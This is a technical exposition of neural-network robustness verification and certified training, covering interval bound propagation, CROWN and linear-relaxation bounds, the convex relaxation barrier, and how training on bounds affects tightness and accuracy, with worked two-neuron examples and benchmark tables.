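The two lower sides of the triangle are a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z. The upper side is the line through (l, 0) and (u, u), which rises by u over a distance of u − l. Hence

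a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

If l = −2 and u = 2, this is a ≤ z/2 + 1, the same inequality we got from the mixed-integer program by letting δ take fractional values. The two match in general, because multiplying a ≤ u·δ by −l, multiplying a ≤ z − l·(1 − δ) by u, and adding the results eliminates δ and leaves the upper line.

The triangle is highest above the true graph at z = 0, where the gap is −u·l/(u − l). With limits −2 and 2 the gap is 1, but with limits −0.1 and 2 it is about 0.095. A neuron that is barely unstable therefore adds little error.

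Minimising the margin over all the triangles together is a linear program, which gives −0.5 on the example. But Wong and Kolter consider solving one for every image and every rival class too slow for training.

### Substituting back to the input

Fast-Lin, an algorithm by Weng and colleagues, needs no linear-programming solver. It gives each unstable ReLU one upper and one lower line, and works backwards through the network:

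1. Write the margin against one rival as an affine function of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each unstable neuron's output with its upper line if its coefficient is negative, and with its lower line if its coefficient is positive. Either replacement can only lower the margin.
3. The result is an affine function of the inputs to that layer. Write these in terms of the previous layer's outputs.
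4. Repeat until only the network's own inputs are left.

In the example, the margin is 2.5 − a1 − a2. Both coefficients are negative, so both neurons get the upper line:

m ≥ 2.5 − (z1/2 + 1) − (z2/2 + 1) = 0.5 − (z1 + z2)/2 = 0.5 − x1.

The minimum of 0.5 − x1 on the square is −0.5. The improvement over IBP comes from the last step, which adds z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 and so cancels x2. IBP cannot make such cancellations because it keeps only the range of each neuron.

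The example does not need a lower line. A single line cannot follow both lower sides of the triangle, but a ≥ αz holds for every slope α from 0 to 1. Fast-Lin sets α = u/(u − l), which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng et al., 2018) introduced CROWN, which chooses α separately for each neuron and raised the certified radius by up to 26% over Fast-Lin. One simple rule minimises the area between the two lines by setting α = 1 if u > −l and α = 0 if u < −l.

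No rule based only on l and u is always best, because the right slope also depends on what the rest of the network does with the neuron. Take a single neuron whose input x lies between −1 and 1, and two possible margins:

| Margin | True minimum | Bound with α = 0 | Bound with α = 1/2 | Bound with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 + ReLU(x) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 + ReLU(x) − x | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

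The first row also shows that backward substitution can be worse than IBP. IBP gives exactly 0.5 because ReLU(x) is never below 0, while Fast-Lin's slope of 1/2 gives 0. Newer solvers improve the slopes by gradient steps, and the α in α,β-CROWN refers to these adjustable slopes.

All of these lines depend on l and u, so the method has to compute those limits first. For the first hidden layer, they follow directly from the ball. For each later layer, the method runs the same backward substitution for every neuron, using the limits it has already found. This step takes most of the time, but Zhang and colleagues needed only about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons. On an MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer, Weng and colleagues' method took 0.16 seconds per image, compared with 21 seconds for a method based on linear programming, and its certified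 radius was only 9% smaller.

### Stopping an optimisation early

Wong and Kolter derived almost the same algorithm from linear programming theory. Every linear program that minimises something has a dual, a second linear program that maximises. Any point that satisfies the dual's constraints gives a lower bound on the original program's minimum.

The two-neuron example shows why. On the relaxed set, a1 − z1/2 − 1 and a2 − z2/2 − 1 are never positive. Adding λ times both of them to the margin, for any λ ≥ 0, therefore cannot raise it:

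m ≥ 2.5 − 2λ − (1 − λ)(a1 + a2) − λ·x1.

If λ is between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is lowest when both outputs equal 2 and x1 = 1, where it equals −1.5 + λ. Setting λ = 0 gives the IBP bound of −1.5, and λ = 1 gives the linear program's −0.5. An optimiser that stopped at λ = 0.9 would return −0.6, a slightly loose but still valid lower bound.

If a solver stops before it finishes minimising the original program, its current point in the relaxed set may have a margin above the minimum, so that margin is not a guaranteed lower bound.

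Wong and Kolter showed that the dual for a whole network has the form of another network, which runs from the output back to the input. This network is almost identical to the one used in backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training. The only free choice is a number α between 0 and 1 for each unstable neuron, which is again the slope of the lower line. Every choice gives a valid bound. Wong and Kolter fix α at u/(u − l) instead of optimising it, so a single backward pass gives the bound once the limits are known. Weng and colleagues point out that, with this choice, Wong and Kolter's method computes the same layer limits as Fast-Lin.

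### The convex relaxation barrier

In 2018, Weng and colleagues' results suggested that more careful optimisation would not make these bounds tight. On one small network, the exact distance to an adversarial input was on average about 2.5 times Fast-Lin's certified radius, and their most computationally demanding linear-programming method raised that radius by only 3%.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that the fast methods of the time, including Fast-Lin, CROWN and the dual method, all approximately solve a relaxation that treats each ReLU separately. For ReLU networks, the tightest relaxation of this kind uses the triangle. Taking the dual doesn't give a tighter bound, because the best dual bound equals the minimum over the triangles.

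Salman and colleagues then computed this best possible bound by solving linear programs, first for the limits of every hidden neuron and then for the final margins. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 machines and took more than 22 years of processor time. For comparison, they also ran a gradient attack, Wong and Kolter's fast method, and an exact mixed-integer solver with a one-hour time limit.

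These are some of the results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Each entry is a share of the test images:

| Training | Radius | Attack finds an error | Not proved robust by the exact solver | Not certified by the best triangle bound | Not certified by the fast method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| on adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.9% | 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
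| on Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

The exact solver often ran out of time on the first two networks, so their true error lies between the third and fourth columns. These results still show that the relaxation itself causes certification to fail. On the network trained with adversarial examples, at least 27% of the test images are robust, but no method based on separate triangles can certify them. The corresponding figure is below 3% on the network trained on the bound.

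A second experiment compared certified radii with the distances at which the attack found adversarial inputs. On MNIST, these distances were 1.5 to 5 times the certified radii for networks trained in the ordinary way or on adversarial examples, and less than 1.5 times for those trained on the bound. On CIFAR-10, they were 1.5 to 2 times the certified radii for all networks. This evidence is weaker because it comes from only ten images per dataset, and part of the gap could come from the attack missing closer adversarial inputs.

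Salman and colleagues called this limit the convex relaxation barrier, and noted that it need not hold back training.

### Splits and cuts

The barrier applies only to methods that relax each ReLU separately and never split it. Splitting a neuron into its on and off cases turns its triangle into a straight line in each case, which makes that neuron's relaxation exact. In the two-neuron network, two splits raised the bound from −0.5 to 0.5. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports that the best current verifiers typically combine convex relaxations with branch and bound in this way.

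Adding inequalities that involve several neurons can also get past the barrier, without splitting. The triangles allow a1 = 2 and a2 = 1 at the point (1, 1), but in the real network a1 + a2 never exceeds 2. Adding the inequality a1 + a2 ≤ 2 removes the false points without removing any real output. Such an inequality is called a cut. With this cut, the bound is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, which is exact.

Multi-neuron relaxations find cuts of this kind systematically. They compute the smallest convex set around the joint inputs and outputs of several neurons in a layer, as *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) explains. A group of k neurons can have 2^k on/off combinations, so the groups have to be small. The first such method, k-ReLU, considers at most k unstable neurons together. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) reports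 that k-ReLU certified 506 perturbation balls on one network, compared with 316 for the single-neuron method RefineZono.

Another way is to bound each neuron separately, using its individual inputs and not only their sum z. The first neuron in the example computes ReLU(x1 + x2). On the square, its output is at most 1 + x1 and also at most 1 + x2. The average of these two bounds is z/2 + 1, the triangle's upper line, so together they are at least as tight. The second neuron's output is at most 1 − x2. Adding 1 + x2 and 1 − x2 gives a1 + a2 ≤ 2, which is again exact. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) uses inequalities that tighten the triangle one neuron at a time. Its fast algorithm gave better results than the best possible method within the barrier.

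Semidefinite relaxations, which Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang applied to these networks in 2018, start from a different description of the ReLU:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, and a·(a − z) = 0.

The last condition contains products of variables. The relaxation replaces each product with a new variable, arranges these variables in a matrix, and requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, which it always is when its entries are the actual products.

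For the two-neuron network, let s = a1 + a2 and d = a1 − a2. Adding the two product conditions gives (s² + d²)/2 = x1·s + x2·d. Since x1 and x2 are at most 1 in absolute value, s²/2 − s is at most |d| − d²/2, which is never more than 1/2. So s is at most 1 + √2, and the margin is at least 2.5 − 2.414, or about 0.09. The semidefinite relaxation gives exactly this bound, which is below the true margin of 0.5 but still certifies the network because it is positive.

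The matrix has a row and a column for each neuron, so 10,000 neurons would need 100 million entries. The extra computation does not always make the bound tighter. Salman and colleagues point out that the triangles give the tighter bound if each layer has only one neuron.

Even unlimited computation on each layer does not make a relaxation exact. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) gives an example in which the first hidden layer has two outputs, u1 and u2. The possible outputs form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two spikes along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, whose true minimum is 1. But any convex set that contains both spikes also contains the midpoint of their tips, (1, 1), where the value is 0. A method that relaxes each layer separately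 cannot exclude this point, however many neurons it considers together.

Mao and colleagues prove that the error can be arbitrarily large, and that relaxing any fixed number of neighbouring layers together does not solve the problem. This result does not depend on P ≠ NP, unlike the theorem that no fast bound can be tight on every network. Splitting avoids the difficulty because the triangle and the two spikes are each convex, so a method that handles them as three cases finds the true minimum of 1.

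### Cost and tightness

For the two-neuron network, where the exact answer is 0.5, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Certified margin | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | −1.5 | about two evaluations of the network |
| Fast-Lin, CROWN | −0.5 | a backward pass for every neuron and every rival class |
| linear program over the triangles | −0.5 | linear programs for every neuron and every rival class |
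| semidefinite relaxation | about 0.09 | an optimisation over a matrix with a row for every neuron |
| multi-neuron relaxation | 0.5 | joint relaxations of many small groups, then a linear program |
| branch and bound | 0.5 | up to 2^k cases for k unstable neurons |

Two neurons are too few to show how large the differences are in practice, but the methods usually rank in this order by computing time. Most of them are too slow for training. Gowal and colleagues timed one training pass over MNIST for a small network on a single graphics processor. Ordinary training took 1.5 seconds, IBP 3.5 seconds, and training against a seven-step attack 8.5 seconds. A later version of Wong and Kolter's method took two minutes, even with random projections to reduce the computation. IBP gives the loosest bound in the table, yet according to Xie and Alanwar it underlies most certified training.

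## Training on the bound instead of the margin

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss on the training images. Robust training aims to lower the highest loss that an adversary could cause at each image. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, trace this goal to work by Madry and colleagues in 2018. In symbols, it is to choose weights θ that minimise

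the average, over training images x with label y, of the maximum of L(θ, x', y) over all x' in the ball around x.

Ordinary training also minimises an average, but without the maximum inside it. That maximum is about as hard to compute as the worst-case margin, so certified training replaces it with an upper bound that is quick to compute.

### From certified margins to a limit on the loss

The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy. It turns the scores into probabilities proportional to e^score and takes minus the natural logarithm of the correct class's probability. Let m_j be the margin against rival j, which is f_y − f_j. As Melis and colleagues write it, the loss then depends only on the margins:

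L = ln(1 + sum over rivals j of e^(−m_j)).

Raising any margin lowers the loss. Now suppose c_j is a certified margin against rival j.

1. At every x' in the ball, m_j(x') is at least c_j, so e^(−m_j(x')) is at most e^(−c_j).
2. Adding up the rivals, the loss at x' is at most ln(1 + sum of e^(−c_j)).
3. This limit is the same for every x', so it also holds for the worst one.

The limit in step 2 is the certified loss. Wong and Kolter proved the inequality for any loss that never rises when a margin grows and does not change when the same number is added to every score. The hinge loss, another common choice, also has both properties.

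The formula works in reverse too. If the certified loss is t, no single term e^(−c_j) can exceed e^t − 1, and therefore

worst-case margin ≥ −ln(e^t − 1).

A certified loss of 1 guarantees a margin of at least −0.54, and a loss of 0.1 guarantees at least 2.25. Lowering the certified loss therefore raises a lower bound on the true margin. The bound reaches zero at a certified loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, and an image with a lower loss than that is provably robust. Every image without a certificate has a certified loss of at least ln 2, so if the average over the training set is 0.07, at most about a tenth of the training images lack a certificate. Images outside the training set have to be checked individually.

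The worst-case margin can fall while its certified lower bound rises. For example, a training step might raise the bound from −2 to −1 but lower the worst-case margin from 1 to 0.5. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) write in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that minimising an upper bound on the worst-case loss guarantees that the worst-case loss is also minimised. That is too strong, since the inequality only guarantees that the worst-case loss does not exceed the bound.

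With more than one rival class, even exact worst-case margins give only an upper limit on the worst loss, because the margins may reach their minimums at different points. Take one input x between −1 and 1 and two rivals with margins 1 + x and 1 − x. Each margin can fall to 0, so the limit is ln(1 + 1 + 1), or about 1.10. But when one margin is 0 the other is 2, so the highest loss at any single point is ln(1 + 1 + e^(−2)), or about 0.76. Kaulen and colleagues call computing the worst loss equivalent to computing the worst-case margin, which is exactly right for two classes and a slight simplification for more.

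### There exist weights such that for all perturbations

Exact margins would not be enough to make robust training easy, because training must also find good weights. Marro and Lombardi studied this problem for a single input, asking whether some allowed setting of the weights makes the network give every point in the perturbation ball the same class as the centre.

The attack question is only whether an adversarial perturbation exists. In the training question, the trainer first picks the weights, and then the adversary, knowing them, picks the perturbation. Problems of the form "there is a choice such that, for every reply, an easily checked condition holds" make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ₂ᵖ, which contains both NP and coNP. Marro and Lombardi prove that the training question is complete for this class, so it is as hard as any problem in it.

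A small formula shows how the reduction from logic works:

(W or X1) and (W or ¬X1).

Let W be a weight, which the trainer sets, and X1 an input, which the adversary sets. As in the clause network, the adversary succeeds by making the formula true. If W is true, both clauses are true and the adversary succeeds with any input. If W is false, the adversary fails because X1 would have to be both true and false. Setting W to false therefore makes the network robust. With p such weights there are 2^p settings, and checking whether even one of them is robust is coNP-complete.

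The problem has to restrict which weights are allowed, because otherwise the trainer could set every weight to zero and the network would give the same class everywhere. It therefore includes a quick test for whether weights are allowed. In the small example, weights would pass the test only if W is 0 or 1 and all the other weights are unchanged. Marro and Lombardi's printed definition requires weights to be robust if they are allowed, but any forbidden weights meet that condition automatically, so the definition makes sense only if we read it as "allowed and robust". In practice, networks must also be accurate on clean images, which rules out constant networks, but the theorem does not rely on any such requirement.

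Most complexity theorists conjecture that the levels of the polynomial hierarchy are all different. If so, no polynomial-time algorithm can find robust weights whenever they exist, even with a device that computes any worst-case margin instantly. Marro and Lombardi suggest that this helps explain why attacks keep breaking published defences. Their explanation is plausible but only weakly supported, because the theorem concerns the worst case, and a training method can be useful without always finding robust weights when they exist.

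With a fast lower bound, the question becomes whether any allowed weights have a positive certified margin. This involves choosing only the weights, and computing the bound is enough to check them, so the question is in NP when the weights have a fixed number of bits. A network with such weights is robust at the input. If no such weights exist, there may still be robust weights that the bound cannot certify.

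### The cost of exact margins

The earlier estimate of 58 days for exact training on CIFAR-10 assumed only 100 epochs, or passes over the training set, and one second per image. Real training runs are longer, and each of the 50,000 images has nine rivals. Gowal and colleagues report a comparatively short run of 350 epochs, which would need

50,000 × 9 × 350 = 157.5 million

exact minimisations. At one second each, they would take five years. The main run had 3,200 epochs, which brings the total to 1.44 billion minimisations and about 46 years.

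More processors would speed up training only up to a point, because each step needs the weights from the one before. The main run had 100,000 steps with 1,600 images each. With 14,400 processors, one for each pair of image and rival in a step, and exactly one second per problem, the run would take 28 hours. But each step has to wait for its slowest problem. Gowal and colleagues allowed their exact solver ten minutes per image when they tested finished networks. If one problem in every step took that long, the run would take almost two years.

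One second is also optimistic early in training. Exact solvers mostly work well on networks that are small or were trained in a way that made them easy to verify, and a network at the start of training is neither.

### Differentiating a minimum

Training needs the gradient of the loss, which measures how the loss changes with each weight. The exact margin has a usable gradient once the minimum that defines it has been found, even though finding it takes a search rather than a formula.

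To see this, give the two-neuron network an adjustable output weight a ≥ 0, so that the margin is

2.5 − a·(ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)).

When both inputs range from −1 to 1, the two neurons together output at most 2, so the worst-case margin is 2.5 − 2a. Suppose a solver finds the worst point (1, 0). If we hold this point fixed, the margin there falls by 2 for each unit increase in a, and the worst-case margin falls at the same rate.

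Danskin's theorem shows that this works in general. If there is a single worst point, the gradient of the minimum is the gradient of the margin at that point, computed as if the point stayed fixed when the weights change. If several points tie and their gradients differ, the minimum has a kink, like ReLU at zero. In the example, every point with x1 = 1 is a worst point, but the gradient is −2 at all of them.

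The obstacle is therefore computation time, not differentiability. A solver that stops early has a lower bound and a point with a low margin, but no exact minimum to differentiate. Training could use the gradient at that point, which amounts to training on an attack, or the gradient of the bound, but other bounds take far less time to compute. Time limits would also affect some images more than others, since solvers tend to take longest on images that are robust by a small margin.

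### One training step with intervals

For a batch of images, a training step with IBP goes as follows:

1. Run the images through the network and compute the ordinary, clean loss.
2. Put a box around each image, from x − ε to x + ε, and carry it through the layers to get a certified margin for each rival.
3. Insert these margins into the cross-entropy formula, which gives the certified loss.
4. Add the two losses with weights κ and 1 − κ, where κ is a number between 0 and 1.
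5. Compute the gradient of this sum by backpropagation, and move the network's weights a small step in the direction that lowers it.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the calculation in step 2 is itself a ReLU network of the same depth. Its inputs are the two corners x − ε and x + ε, and its outputs are the certified margins. It classifies an image correctly exactly when the bound certifies the original network on that image. Ordinary training software can therefore optimise the bound without a special solver.

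In the two-neuron network, start with a = 1, κ = 1/2 and a step size of 0.1. At the origin both neurons output 0, so the clean margin is 2.5 whatever a is. The clean loss is 0.08, and its gradient with respect to a is zero. Intervals allow each neuron to reach 2, so the certified margin is 2.5 − 4a = −1.5. The certified loss is 1.70, and it rises by 3.27 per unit of a. Half of that is 1.64, so the first step lowers a by 0.164. Repeating this gives:

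| Steps taken | a | Interval bound | Worst-case margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.84 | −0.85 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.70 | −0.29 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 1.34 |

After three steps, the interval bound certifies the image. The network was already robust at the start, and its worst-case margin more than doubled only because training had to raise the bound.

### What a loose bound demands of the weights

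The network is robust on this square as long as a < 1.25. The linear bound, 2.5 − 3a, is positive only for a below about 0.83. The interval bound is positive only for a < 0.625, half the limit for the true margin.

If this were the only training image, a = 0 would be best. A second image, from the rival class, creates a conflict. It is at (3, 0), again with a ball of half-width 1. Both neurons are on throughout this ball, and together they output 2·x1, which is at least 4. The worst-case margin in favour of the rival class is therefore 4a − 2.5. The linear bound is exact here because no neuron is unstable. Interval bounds let each neuron's output range from 1 to 5, so they give only 2a − 2.5.

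| Method | Certifies the first image if | Certifies the second image if | Certifies both if |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact margin | a < 1.25 | a > 0.625 | 0.625 < a < 1.25 |
| linear bound | a < 0.83 | a > 0.625 | 0.625 < a < 0.83 |
| interval bound | a < 0.625 | a > 1.25 | never |

With a = 1, the network is robust at both images, but the interval bound certifies neither. No other value of a lets the interval bound certify both.

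Training can also change the first layer. If both neurons compute ReLU(x1), intervals give the exact margin for both images, and any a between 0.625 and 1.25 works. Ignoring x2 does no harm here, because x2 is not needed to separate the two images. On real data, a change that tightens the bound may also remove information that the classifier needs.

### Raising the radius gradually

Interval bounds are extremely loose in a network with random weights. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and random weights of ±1/√1000, the positive and negative terms of an ordinary evaluation largely cancel, so the signal stays roughly the same size. The interval calculation adds the absolute values of the weights instead, which multiplies the radius by about 32. If the intervals are wide and centred near zero, the ReLU then halves them. Three such layers widen the intervals by a factor of about 4,000, and training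 on the resulting bound mostly pushes the weights towards zero.

Gowal and colleagues avoid this by starting at ε = 0, where the box is a single point and the certified loss equals the clean loss. For MNIST, they train on the clean loss for 2,000 steps, raise ε steadily over the next 10,000, and continue at the full radius up to step 60,000. For CIFAR-10, they train on the clean loss for 5,000 steps and raise ε over the next 50,000, out of 100,000 in total. The final training radius for CIFAR-10 is 10% larger than the test radius, because training with a somewhat larger radius tends to give better results on new images.

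Without this schedule, training failed in experiments on MNIST at radius 0.4. No network trained at the full radius from the start got above 11.35% accuracy, the accuracy of labelling every digit a 1. Kaulen and colleagues report that Shi and colleagues shortened the schedule in 2021 by using a special initialisation, an extra penalty on the weights and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network.

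While ε rises, κ falls from 1 to either 1/2 or 0. Its final value controls how much clean accuracy the trainer gives up for certified accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained a large network on CIFAR-10 with IBP at radius 8/255. With a final κ of 1/2, it misclassified 49.0% of clean test images, and IBP failed to certify 72.7%. With a final κ of 0, the figures were 58.4% and 70.8%. Dropping the clean loss at the end lowered clean accuracy by about nine percentage points and raised certified accuracy by about two.

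The mixture of clean and certified loss is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst loss. In the two-neuron network with a = 1, the worst loss is 0.47. The mixed loss is 0.89 with κ = 1/2, but 0.24 with κ = 0.9. Certificates remain valid because they depend on the certified margins, not on the training loss.

### Training on attacks

Adversarial training, the method Madry and colleagues used, replaces the inner maximum with the loss at the worst point that an attack finds. This loss is only a lower bound on the true maximum, so driving it to zero doesn't prove that the network is robust.

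In the two-neuron network, let a = 2, so the worst-case margin is −1.5. A gradient attack that starts at (−0.5, 0) gets stuck there, as before, with an attacked margin of 2.5. This margin does not depend on a, so training does not change a. From (0.5, 0), the attack moves to the edge x1 = 1 and reaches a true worst point. By Danskin's theorem, the training step then uses the gradient of the exact margin, without the distortion that a loose bound introduces. Adversarial training can therefore work very well, but we cannot tell from the loss whether it has.

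Even with random restarts, an attack can miss a perturbation that causes a misclassification. Gowal and colleagues show an example in which an attack with 200 steps and ten restarts failed to make a small network misclassify an image of an eight. An exhaustive search found a perturbation of the same size, 0.1, that made the network classify the image as a two.

They also compared the two kinds of training on MNIST at radius 0.3. Each entry is a share of the test images:

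| Training | Errors on clean images | Errors the attack finds | Highest possible error under any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| adversarial | 0.70% | 3.73% | no useful limit |
| IBP | 1.66% | 6.12% | 8.05% |

The last column comes from an exact solver with a time limit, backed up by a linear program. For the adversarially trained network, these methods gave nothing better than the trivial bound of 100%. That network makes fewer errors in both of the other columns and may well be more robust. But the IBP network is the only one for which we can be sure that the adversary fails on at least 91.95% of the images.

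### First results

Wong and Kolter published the first version of their method in 2017. On MNIST at radius 0.1, it produced a small convolutional network with a clean error of 1.80% and a certified error of 5.82%, meaning that 5.82% of test images had no proof of robustness. An ordinary network with the same architecture had a clean error of 1.07%, but an attack raised its error to 81.68%. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* had reported the only other certified error for this task at the time, 35%, using a method limited to two-layer networks. Wong and Kolter's training took five hours on one graphics processor, between a hundred and a thousand times as long as ordinary training.

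In 2018, Gowal and colleagues trained much larger networks with IBP. Their largest CIFAR-10 network had 230,000 hidden neurons, a size at which they could not run a later version of Wong and Kolter's method. They also trained a network on ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with 1,000 classes and a radius of 1/255. Its certified error was 93.87%, lower than the 99.9% expected from random guessing, but its clean error was 84.04%, compared with 48.84% after ordinary training.

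CROWN-IBP, the method that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses a tighter bound to get through the unstable early phase. It computes limits for the hidden neurons with intervals and then runs the backward substitution of CROWN only for the final margins. This requires one backward calculation per class, whereas full CROWN needs one for every neuron in the network. The loss uses the mixture

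(1 − β) × interval bound + β × CROWN-IBP bound.

Since both bounds lie below the true margin, their mixture does too, unlike the mixture with the clean loss. For the two-neuron network and β = 1/2, the mixture of bounds is 2.5 − 3.5a. In most experiments β falls from 1 to 0 as ε rises, so training ends with the interval bound alone. The exception is CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, where β stays at 1.

These are the lowest certified errors from that period for the three methods. The column "dual method" refers to later versions of Wong and Kolter's:

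| Images and radius | Dual method | IBP | CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 3.01% | 2.23% | 2.24% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 26.92% | 8.05% | 7.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 46.11% | 49.98% | 46.03% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.22% | 70.81% | 66.94% |

The comparison is not entirely even, because most of the IBP figures come from an exact solver, while the CROWN-IBP figures come from fast bounds and might be lower with exact checking. For the last IBP figure, Gowal and colleagues had published 67.96%, but they told Zhang and colleagues that they had added an attack loss when training this network. Without that loss the figure was 72.91%, which Zhang and colleagues reduced to 70.81% with different training settings.

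At the small radius on CIFAR-10, the dual method did better than IBP and almost as well as CROWN-IBP. At the larger radii, IBP and CROWN-IBP were clearly ahead, although the intervals they both use give the loosest bounds. Even so, for the best network at 8/255, the bound certified only a third of the test set. That network also misclassified 54.02% of clean test images, compared with 16.66% after ordinary training in Gowal and colleagues' experiments.

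## What training on a bound does to the network

The gap between a network's certified margin and its worst-case margin depends on the network's weights, so training can narrow it, as three steps of interval training did for the two-neuron network. The effect is much larger on real networks, and it reduces their accuracy.

### How well the intervals fit

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) measures how closely IBP's bounds fit the network's true outputs, using a ratio called tightness. Tightness is the width of the smallest box that contains every output the network can produce on the perturbation ball, divided by the width of the box that IBP computes. The intervals are exact when this ratio is 1 and almost useless when it is close to 0.

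Without its ReLUs, the two-neuron network adds x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, which gives 2·x1. When both inputs lie between −1 and 1, the output ranges from −2 to 2, but interval arithmetic gives bounds of −4 and 4, so the tightness is 0.5. The bounds are loose because x2 reaches the output along two paths with opposite signs, and interval arithmetic doesn't account for the cancellation.

Mao and colleagues prove that intervals are exact for two linear layers only if all paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign, so that nothing cancels in this way. This is a severe restriction. Suppose the outputs are x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, and none of the weights is zero. Four paths run through each hidden neuron, one from each input to each output. Each of the neuron's four weights occurs in two of these paths, so the product of the four path values is a square and therefore positive. But three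 of the effects of inputs on outputs are positive and one is negative, so the product would have to be negative if each path had the same sign as its effect. Intervals therefore can't be exact for any such network. With ten inputs and ten outputs, we could freely choose the signs of only 19 of the 100 effects.

Random weights are far from meeting this condition. For two linear layers with 500 hidden neurons between them, the expected tightness is about 0.056, and for four layers of that width it is at most about 0.003. Mao and colleagues also prove that for linear networks, under some technical conditions, a small step that lowers the extra loss from the intervals does not lower the tightness.

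This was tested on a four-layer convolutional ReLU network trained on CIFAR-10. The exact output range is too hard to compute for a network of that size, so tightness was measured for a ball of inputs so small that no ReLU switches on or off within it. On a small MNIST network, this estimate was within about 0.5% of the exact value for radii up to 0.05.

Three methods in the table use intervals less than IBP does. COLT does not use them, IBP-R uses them as a mild penalty, and SABR computes them for a small box inside the ball. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier publications.

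| Training | Radius | Tightness | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adversarial | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | not reported |
| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| adversarial | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | not reported |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
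| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

IBP gives a good bound on a network trained with it, even though the same bound seemed too loose to be useful on an ordinary network. At the smaller radius, its intervals are about 800 times as tight on the IBP-trained network as on the one trained on attacks. At the larger radius, the IBP-trained network's intervals are almost exact.

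### Stable neurons and faster exact answers

Narrower intervals also stabilise neurons, because they are less likely to contain zero. Mao and colleagues, citing Müller and colleagues, report that about 1% of neurons are unstable for the networks and radii that researchers typically study. Stability also depends on the relaxation used in training. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found that neurons stabilised during training under a relaxation called hBox, while a larger share stayed unstable under CROWN.

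This makes exact verification require less computation, because branch and bound has fewer neurons to split and tighter bounds for discarding cases. The MNIST results of Salman and colleagues are consistent with this. The attack and the exact solver together left 18.5% of the test images undecided for the network trained on adversarial examples, but only 1.1% for the one trained on Wong and Kolter's bound.

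More direct evidence comes from outside classification. Engineers often replace an expensive simulation with a small ReLU network, called a surrogate, and then search for the input that minimises its output. They can use the same mixed-integer program as for the worst-case margin. Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, added penalties to the training loss that target the difficulty of this program:

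- the distance between the lower and upper limits of each hidden neuron
- the number of unstable neurons
- the gap between the network's output and the bound from the linear relaxation, at the training points

These penalties cut solving times by up to four orders of magnitude while accuracy stayed competitive. The speed-up may not carry over to classifiers, because a verifier can stop as soon as a lower bound is positive, whereas solving the surrogate problem requires the minimum itself. But the result shows that training can make an exact problem much easier to solve without changing the solver.

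### The price in accuracy

In the interval formula, each layer multiplies the radius by the absolute values of its weights, so training on intervals pushes weights towards zero, especially those whose contributions would cancel without the absolute values. A neuron that is off throughout the ball adds nothing to the radius, so training also favours switching neurons off. Both changes reduce the network's capacity to fit the data.

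Small weights alone can't explain the rise in tightness, however. Halving all the weights of a layer halves both the true box and the interval box, so their ratio stays the same. The signs and pattern of the weights must also change. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) points out that a carefully tuned penalty on the absolute values of the weights does not have the same effect as training on intervals.

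In the table above, clean accuracy falls at both radii as tightness rises. Kaulen and colleagues describe certified networks in general as far worse on clean data than conventionally trained ones. How certified accuracy varies with tightness depends on the radius. At 2/255, IBP-R has the highest certified accuracy with a tightness of only 0.033, so IBP's much stronger pressure towards tightness is more than the task requires. At 8/255, the two tightest networks have the highest certified accuracy.

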